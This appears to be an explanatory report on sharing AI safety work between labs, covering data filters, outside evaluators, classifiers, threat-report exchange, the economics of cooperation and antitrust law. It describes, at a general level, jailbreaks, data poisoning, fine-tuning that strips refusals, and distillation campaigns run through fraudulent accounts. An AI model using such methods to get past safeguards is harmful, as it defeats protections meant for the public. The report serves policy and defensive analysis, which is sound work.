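# Sharing Safety Work Across AI Labs: Data Filtering, External Pre-Deployment Testing and the Division of Labour in Open-Model Safety

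## Who does safety work on AI models, and what they could share

AI safety work means finding out what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do and making that harm less likely. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Since 2023, government institutes, independent testing organisations, universities and non-profits have done a growing share of the work. Much of what these groups need stays the same from one model to the next. Testers can put the same set of questions about chemical weapons to any model that answers questions, and a program that detects requests for malware can screen messages to any chatbot.

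The term *safety infrastructure* covers reusable resources: data filters, test suites, safety classifiers, threat reports and secure access for testers. In principle, one group could build a resource and many could use it. How far this works in practice depends on when in a model's development the resource is used and who holds the model at that stage.

### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote, divides the process into six stages, though in practice they overlap.

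Developers start by gathering a huge amount of training data from across the internet, removing duplicates and deciding what else to leave out. This stage includes data filtering, which means removing chosen material, such as papers on making a virus more dangerous, so that the model never learns from it.

The next stage is pretraining. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. For a language model, the training program presents a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to hold a great deal of information about the world. A pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading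 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but has no consistent way of responding to requests.

In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as sample answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. At this stage the model learns to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, so anyone who has the weights may be able to fine-tune the model again, which can undo the refusals.

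The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers usually add a safety classifier at this stage. This is a separate model that labels users' messages and the main model's answers as harmful or harmless, so that the service can block the harmful ones. After releasing the product to the public, the developer monitors how people use it and issues corrections.

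Safeguards added at these stages differ in how well they persist when a model is copied. If a developer successfully keeps some knowledge out of pretraining, every copy of the model lacks it unless someone later trains the model on it. Refusals learned in fine-tuning are also copied with the weights but are easier to undo. A classifier is part of the product, so someone who copies only the model doesn't get it. Since different companies sometimes carry out different stages, the company best placed to add a safeguard may never deal with the people who use the finished product.

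### Closed and open-weight models

A *closed* model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host. People use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. A company can offer both kinds. OpenAI, for example, sells access to closed models and released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

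Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and training code private, so calling these models "open source", as people often do, usually overstates what the developers have released. This matters for safety work because someone who downloads the weights cannot simply look up what the developer filtered out of the training data.

Open weights have several benefits. A small laboratory that could never pay for pretraining can adapt an open model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. A firm can run the model on its own machines, which keeps sensitive records in-house, and researchers can study its internal workings directly.

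Developers who release a model's weights lose the ability to correct a fault for all users at once or cut off an account, as the developer of a closed model can. They also can't recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to analyse their training decisions before they begin, because nobody can revise those decisions after release and altered versions are hard to trace once they spread. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can trivially disable filters that sit outside a downloaded model, and advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Capabilities that closed models offer behind safeguards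 will therefore probably be available in downloadable models within months.

### Five kinds of safety infrastructure

| Kind | Who can build it | Who can use it | Is copying cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Developers, universities, non-profits and institutes with subject knowledge | Whoever pretrains a model | Yes, though running one over a full training set is not |
| Test suites and test software | Anyone with subject knowledge and programmers | Anyone who can send the model requests | Yes, but test questions lose value once models have trained on them |
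| Safety classifiers | Groups with many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Anyone who runs a model as a service | Yes, with a running cost for every request checked |
| Threat reports | Those who see attacks: developers, data-centre operators, governments | Anyone whom the owner trusts with them | Yes, which is why owners hold them back |
| Access for outside testers | For a closed model, only the developer | The testers whom the developer admits | No |

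**Data filters.** A filter sorts documents into those to keep and those to discard, using a list of terms, a trained program or a combination. A university group can write one, but only developers and a few well-equipped research groups can use it, because filtering has to happen before or during pretraining. Filtering is attractive because its effects are durable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 experiment, Deep Ignorance, which found that filtering text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than safeguards added after training did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that filtering may also remove some of a model's beneficial abilities.

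**Test suites and test software.** A test suite is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers; test software runs the model on the tasks and records what it does. They are the easiest things for one organisation to build and another to use. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, published a chemistry suite named DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. Any public suite is vulnerable to contamination, because questions posted online can end up in the next model's training data. A good score is then weak evidence of what the model can do with a new problem.

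**Safety classifiers.** Most closed models offered through an API come with a built-in safety classifier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), written after a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, reports that people who build on open models often have to find their own. It describes a young market in which several groups had made the same tool and the tools often did not work together. A good shared classifier would help a small firm that wants to run an open model responsibly, but it would not stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person would leave the classifier out.

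**Threat reports.** A threat report describes an observed attack or attempted misuse, such as a new way around a model's refusals or a campaign to steal weights. No single party sees all such activity. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that government agencies could share profiles of hostile groups, unpatched software flaws and alerts about operations in progress, while companies could share incident reports, technical details of new attack methods and early signs of a coordinated campaign. Both *AI Integrity* and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommend a dedicated body modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that other industries use to exchange security warnings. *AI Security Priorities* adds that researchers could use collected records of real incidents to build tools and check response plans.

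**Access for outside testers.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluation depends on: computing power, access to the model, test sets, tools for running and scoring tests, and the money and agreements that keep these available over time. The developer of a closed model controls access to it and often some of the other resources. That access may be limited to the model's answers or extend to its internal workings. According to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London testing organisation Apollo Research, outsiders until recently often received only the final version, shortly before release. That is too late to catch harm from a model that the company has already been using internally.

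Access to a model costs more to share than software does, because each new tester may need a secure connection, a contract and the time of the developer's staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations of the most advanced models as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. Open-weight models are a partial exception. Any researcher can study the weights after release without asking the developer, but the training data and the developer's internal records usually remain unavailable.

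### How the work spread, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, developers did most of the safety work on the largest models themselves. They remain indispensable to it because only they have the unreleased closed models, the training data and the computing power to make another version. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

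Small specialist organisations were among the first outsiders to get inside access to AI companies' models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of ARC Evals, a team incubated by the Alignment Research Center, and counts 2023 as its first full year of operation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also names Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and notes that such evaluators often concentrate on particular risks. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them from the inside, which no developer can do. At the start of 2026, however, most outside assessment still relied on public access, and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for anything more.

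These organisations have since begun to bargain together. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a first standard for independent evaluations in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In the Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked each company to admit several evaluators and let them state publicly where their conclusions differ. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's twelve members are independent enough to make these requests, because their staff and funders overlap so heavily with the industry and with effective altruist charities. This overlap affects how much readers can rely on a finding when the evaluator is the only outsider who saw the evidence, though it does not show that any particular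 finding is wrong.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. An industry body like this can pass confidential safety information among competitors, who would not publish it and might hesitate to share it directly.

Governments followed within months. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering testing before release. The US institute became CAISI in 2025 and, by October 2026, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), a division of the Commerce Department. Governments have classified threat intelligence that AI companies lack, so a state tester can check whether a model would help a particular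 hostile group with a particular plan, while a private tester has to guess at the group and the plan.

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union have belonged to an international network since 2024. They published their first guide to best practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On the same occasion, UK AISI showed its newly released Engineering Playbook, one of several evaluation tools presented.

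A government institute can also stop sharing its work. Staff of the American centre now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. It may still test models, but other groups can reuse little of what it learns.

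Universities and non-profit research groups have long studied AI safety. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought many of them together with company engineers in San Francisco to plan open safety tools, at the meeting François and colleagues describe. Academics are the freest to publish because they have no product to protect and usually no state secrets to keep. But Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe closed models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

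In 2026 outside evaluation of AI models started to shift from voluntary to obligatory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The first pilots in which evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI also took place that year, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

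### Publishing, sharing a tool and giving access

People who call for AI companies to "share their safety work" may mean any of three things, and a company can do one without the others.

Readers of published research learn that a method works and roughly how, but they have to rebuild it themselves. A paper on a data filter may leave out the labelled documents used to train the filter, which can be the expensive part. Publication reaches more people than other ways of sharing, including hostile ones, and nobody can withdraw it.

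Sharing a working tool means handing over the filter, classifier or test software itself. The recipient doesn't have to rebuild it, but somebody has to maintain it, explain it and keep it compatible with systems its makers never saw. François and colleagues found duplicated and incompatible tools, which suggests that this support work is a bigger job than releasing the code.

When a lab gives outsiders access to its model or records, they can form a judgement, but the lab transfers no tools and need not publish the underlying evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information behind its safety decisions because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It shows the information to evaluators instead, and they report their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public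 then has to trust the evaluators, whereas a published method would have let other researchers check for themselves.

Access to joint testing also doesn't guarantee control over it. Adan and colleagues examined the published record of three joint tests by the international network of institutes. For the 2025 test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone, and a documentary study can miss work that nobody wrote up. But they found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed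 a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. They could choose what to test, but needed someone else's permission to repeat the test on the next model.

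## Why pooling defences is hard

The argument for pooling defences is that safety tools cost a lot to build but little to copy, so one lab's work could protect the users of many models. It also holds that every lab gains when all labs have good protection, because someone who wants help with a weapon can pick the model with the weakest protection. Each premise is partly true, and the exceptions explain much of why AI companies share less than the argument suggests they should.

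### Testing the premises

Labs can share software at little extra cost, although a lab that copies a filter still has to fit it to its own systems. By contrast, each outside tester given access to a model adds to the developer's costs. Pooling saves the most when the expensive part of a defence is knowledge that stays the same from one model to the next, such as which topics in virology are dangerous.

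The premise about misusers holds only among models that are capable enough for the task. An unprotected model that can't plan a cyberattack is no substitute for a protected one that can. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers helped to develop a bill on the subject, cites UK AISI estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On those figures, safeguards on the best closed models allow some months for repairing vulnerable software. Many would-be misusers also simply try the chatbot they already have, so a safeguard at one lab stops some of them whatever its rivals do.

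The premise holds almost exactly for *distillation*, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them so that it acquires similar abilities. According to Just Security, Chinese labs have used deceptive accounts to distil closed American models on an industrial scale. An American company could make this harder by offering a new model only to trusted partners at first. But if several companies have comparable models, a lab with access to any one of them can still distil it, so the other companies' restrictions achieve little.

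The conclusion that every lab gains is the weakest part of the argument. A lab benefits from other labs' safeguards indirectly, through fewer scandals and less risk of a harsh law. Most of the harm from an engineered virus would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of any lab, so a company that counts only its own gains will spend less on prevention than the public would want. A lab with a reputation for safety might also win customers when a careless rival gets into trouble.

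### Free riding, weakest links and the competitive penalty

Three separate problems can stop labs from cooperating even when cooperation would benefit them all.

*Free riding* affects public goods, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. A published test suite is an example. Every lab wants one but would prefer that another lab pay for it, so it may never exist. The remedy is to share the cost or find a funder, such as a government, that doesn't need to profit from the result.

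In a *weakest-link problem*, the safety of the whole group depends on its least protected member. A lab may be willing to pay for its own safeguard but still hold back until it is assured that every other lab will pay too, because otherwise its money is wasted.

A *competitive penalty* is the business a lab loses because a safeguard makes its product later, more expensive or less useful than a rival's. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this kind of commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety. For example, a US executive order in 2026 called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. A company that allowed the government more time would fall behind competitors that kept to 30 days. A rule that binds every competitor can remove this penalty, but assurance that rivals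 are careful can't if a lab can still take their customers by being less careful.

### An example with five labs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five labs make equally capable models and each can filter dangerous biology out of its training data. If all five filter, each gains 2. If even one doesn't, people who want to misuse a model will use that lab's, and no lab gains anything. Each lab that filters gives up 1 in either case.

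If a lab expects the other four to filter, it gains 2 and gives up 1 by filtering too, which leaves it 1 ahead. If it doesn't filter, it gets nothing. Filtering is therefore worthwhile, and free riding is impossible because the benefit disappears when a lab drops out.

If filtering also carries a competitive penalty, because customers in drug research prefer an unfiltered model, a lab that filters loses sales worth 1.5. Its net gain from filtering is then 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it does better by dropping out, even though it trusts the other four labs completely. The other four face the same calculation and drop out too.

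A shared filter changes the result again. If one group builds the filter and the labs only have to install and run it, the cost to each lab might fall from 1 to 0.2. Filtering then brings a lab a net gain of 2 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.3, which is small but enough to make filtering worthwhile.

| Situation | Result of filtering if the other four filter | Result of filtering if no other lab does |
|---|---|---|
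| Own filter, no lost sales | +1 | −1 |
| Own filter, lost sales of 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Shared filter, lost sales of 1.5 | +0.3 | −1.7 |

The right-hand column shows why "nobody filters" is stable in every case. A lab that starts filtering alone bears the cost and gets no protection. Even with the shared filter and no lost sales, it would lose 0.2. A cheap tool can make filtering worthwhile if all five labs do it, but it gives no lab a reason to start alone.

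A lab has to be very confident that its rivals will filter before filtering is worthwhile for it. Suppose it thinks each of the other four will filter with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that all four do is then *p*⁴, and the lab's expected gain from filtering is 2*p*⁴. In the first row of the table, filtering is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 84%. In the last row, where the cost and the lost sales add up to 1.7, *p* has to exceed 96%. A trustworthy check that each lab has run the filter could therefore matter as much as the filter.

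Anthropic has publicly taken a similar conditional position, though on the speed of development rather than on filtering. An article in Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company can sincerely hold that view and still never slow down if the condition is never met.

The effect of an agreement also depends on where the lost customers go. If they only move among the five labs, an agreement that binds all five leaves them no unfiltered model to switch to. No lab loses sales, and each ends up 1 ahead even if it pays for its own filter. If customers can switch to a sixth lab outside the agreement, the five labs still lose sales, and misusers will go to the sixth lab too.

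Suppose a piece of test software costs 4 to build and brings each of the five labs a benefit of 2 by finding faults in its own models, whether or not the other labs use it. The total benefit would be 10, at a cost of 4. But a lab that builds the software alone loses 2, so no lab builds it. If all five split the cost, each pays 0.8 and comes out 1.2 ahead. However, a lab can free ride: if it refuses to contribute and the other four pay 1 each, it still gets the full benefit of 2 and pays nothing.

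The four labs could withhold the software from the lab that didn't pay. That is reasonable for test software, but withholding the filter in the earlier example would defeat its purpose, because misusers would turn to the excluded lab's model. The builders of a filter may do better to give it away, even to a competitor that contributed nothing.

### Secrets, liability, blind spots and borders

Some safety knowledge is an *information hazard*, meaning true information that is risky to spread. Anyone who reads a report on a new way around a model's refusals learns the method, and a published filter can reveal what its makers consider dangerous. This justifies restricting some material, but not all of it. Companies can openly publish how they vet staff, report incidents or divide authority so that no single employee can leak a model. They can share details of attacks only within a smaller group,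 as cybersecurity firms already do, but small labs outside the group, which may need those details most, then miss them.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety work than from threat reports. The records of a data filter reveal what a lab trains on, and a technique that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also make it a better product. Companies can often remove the secrets from threat reports. Just Security lists information that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks companies could usefully exchange to catch distillation, including the network origins of suspicious accounts and *hashed* prompts. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Two labs can compare hashes to learn that they received the same prompt without revealing it, though an attacker can usually defeat the comparison by rewording the prompt. Labs can't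 share a training technique this way, because the recipient has to understand it to use it.

A lab that gives away a tool such as a data filter may also worry about being sued when the tool fails. If a competitor relies on the filter and its model then helps someone make a poison, the victims may sue both companies, including the lab that built the filter, over a product that lab never sold. The usual solution is a contract in which the recipient agrees to test the tool and accept responsibility for using it, but the contract doesn't bind the victims. A jointly funded body with its own insurance could own the tool instead, which would at least keep the risk away from the lab that built it.

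A more technical worry is that a shared defence misses the same attacks everywhere. If five labs all use a classifier that misses one attack in ten, an attack that gets through at one lab gets through at all of them. But separate classifiers would give an attacker who can move between labs a better chance of getting past at least one. If the five labs used equally good classifiers that made independent mistakes, someone who tried the same attack at every lab would succeed at least once about 41% of the time, compared with 10% for the shared classifier.

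Variety does help when a lab puts one defence behind another. If every lab runs the shared classifier and adds an independent one of its own, the attacker succeeds somewhere only about 4% of the time. The shared tool works best here as a minimum that each lab builds on. These calculations still don't account for attackers' ability to study a shared tool for as long as they like, especially if they have a copy, and use any gap they find against every lab before anyone fixes it.

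Distrust between countries limits pooling. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3. American companies are unlikely to send Moonshot their reports on how they detect distillation. Yet if the least protected capable model is a Chinese one that anyone can download, a pool of only American labs leaves out the lab that matters most. Rivals who don't trust each other can still share things that the recipient can inspect and that reveal little, such as a test method or a filter's code. The five-lab example suggests that American labs would have a selfish reason to do so.

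### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, restricts agreements between competitors. The main US provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists direct restraints on price, output levels, competitive bidding and market allocation as the typical examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harms to competition against the benefits.

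Safety arguments carry less weight in antitrust cases than a newcomer might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the antitrust laws, which are based on the assumption that competition serves the public. A lab that agrees with its rivals to delay a product can't count on a court to accept safety as a justification.

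Most exchanges of safety information are very different from that kind of agreement. The table shows how US law usually treats five types of conduct, and what would change under a bill that senators introduced in July 2026.

| Conduct | Usual position in US law | Under the July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| A lab publishes its methods, or decides alone to delay a model | Legal, because there is no agreement | No change |
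| Labs exchange technical details of attacks | Usually legal, under the rule of reason | Exempt if security is the exclusive purpose |
| A lab gives a competitor a filter or test software | Usually legal, under the rule of reason | Exempt on the same condition |
| Labs agree to delay or limit a release | Risky, because it may count as a restraint on output | Exempt on the same condition, with prior notice to the Justice Department |
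| Labs fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal per se | Still illegal |

An agreement requiring every lab to filter its training data is harder to classify than one lab giving others a filter. The agreement limits what the companies offer their customers, so it looks more like a restraint on output, and a cautious lawyer would treat it as one.

Uncertainty can deter even exchanges that are probably legal. Another Lawfare article, from March 2026, argues that the mere perception of possible enforcement can put off risk-averse companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, used to offer general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in late 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies were working on new ones in July 2026. A company can ask either agency for its view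 of a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Companies that set up a formal joint research venture can limit the damages they might have to pay by notifying the agencies. Just Security points out that this suits contracts better than a researcher who has found a flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another lab the same afternoon.

The best evidence of how much cooperation this uncertainty has prevented is testimony on distillation by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. But the International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation, while still unsure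 what they could lawfully share. Fear of antitrust law appears to limit cooperation without stopping it. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law when competition is what makes them reluctant, and no exemption would recover the 1.5 in lost sales that stopped the five labs.

### Exemptions, existing and proposed

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that companies were reluctant to exchange warnings about cyberattacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims, so the agencies issued a statement that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing. In 2015 Congress went further and passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted the exchange of certain cybersecurity information, and related help, from the antitrust laws. That exemption doesn't cover most risks specific to AI, such as a model that helps to design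 a pathogen.

The Law Reform Institute, a non-profit group, developed a proposal for AI in 2025. An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed an exemption in June 2026, and members of both parties introduced a bill in both chambers on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

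The first part of the exemption covers information and assistance that competitors give each other to deal with these risks. The bill defines assistance to include software and data, so a shared filter for biological weapons would qualify. Recipients must have internal controls that limit other uses of what they receive. The second part covers agreements to delay or otherwise limit the development, training or release of AI, which would probably include an agreement that all labs must filter. Companies making such an agreement must first send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They don't have to wait for approval, and the public would not see the notice.

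In either case, a company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. This limits abuse, but it also reduces the certainty the bill was meant to provide, because a company could still be sued and have to defend its motives in court. Even if it succeeds, the Attorney General can seek an order to stop the conduct by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall. The bill also expressly prohibits using information exchanges as a cover for price-fixing, boycotts or dividing a market, but it has no such list for agreements on delay, which are more likely to harm customers.

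On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that any company may slow down by itself and object only to companies agreeing to slow down together. They want three times their losses in compensation, which is normal in US antitrust cases.

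The antitrust complaint over an alleged agreement between AI companies to slow down rests almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Whatever the merits of the case, that argument gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even questions about what is legal. But because the suit is about slowing down, it isn't evidence that labs would get into trouble for sharing a classifier.

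Officials were sceptical of a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, noted that AI companies were asking for regulations that could keep out new competitors while also seeking an antitrust exemption. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious about this," he said, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but by October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The bill's supporters had made some progress earlier in the year, when senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress had enacted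 no exemption for AI when the subscribers sued in September.

Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance from the agencies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from a panel of experts asked about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption and thought guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against other social benefits. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

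Guidance tells companies what the federal agencies will do, but as the September lawsuit shows, it can't stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. There is therefore a fairly good case for legislation covering the exchange of information and tools. The objections to legislation are mostly about agreed delays. The sponsors put both into one bill, which exposed the more modest proposal on sharing to the opposition that agreed delays attract.

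An American exemption would also apply only in the United States. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver. European Union law prohibits anticompetitive agreements but exempts those whose benefits meet certain conditions. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

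One member of the Chamber's panel wanted to avoid the problem by regulating AI before release. If a law required every lab to filter its data, the labs would not need to agree with each other, and none would lose customers to a competitor covered by the same law. Legislators would then have to decide what the filter should remove, which the labs have not settled.

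## Threat reports, safety classifiers and test software that are already shared

AI companies already share some of their defences, despite free riding and fear of antitrust claims. Six large developers exchange threat reports privately, and several organisations publish safety classifiers and test software for anyone to download.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

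The agreement covers three kinds of information. *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) and data poisoning (planting material in the training data to corrupt the model). *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, so a report might describe the attackers or their methods. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A lab that finds such an ability in a new model can warn the others what to look for in their own.

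The agreement also limits what a company may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. For instance, a member may use a jailbreak reported by a rival to write new tests, or to generate training examples that fix the same weakness in its own model. It may not use the report to improve its product in other ways. This restriction makes it easier for a lab to admit a weakness to a competitor, and the lab's lawyers can cite it if anyone alleges collusion.

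The Forum describes the channel only in general terms, as legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI issued reports on misuse, the Forum made sure that the relevant researchers at the other companies heard about them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the material to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

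In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't say how many reports there had been or give an example of a flaw that a member had fixed. The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't work out whether or how the Forum enforces it.

One outside test suggests that the agreement has not made its members' defences equally strong. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google had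 been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. A lab that receives a report still has to build the safeguard and accept the loss of speed and customers. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses.

### Sharing evidence of distillation

Outsiders know most about the labs' exchange of information on distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copying a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy can learn a skill such as writing code but little, if any, of the original's safety training.

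On the day the Forum published that brief, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company has to link the accounts to each other before it can detect a campaign.

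Linking the activity in a campaign is harder when it runs across several companies. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It describes laboratories that sent requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through cloud services, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens called "transfer stations". Some of these routes hide the user's identity, and the laboratories' software switches to another route when a company blocks one.

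Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April on an exchange between the three companies that is meant to detect such campaigns. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies needed guidance on export control law as well as antitrust law, especially for distillation.

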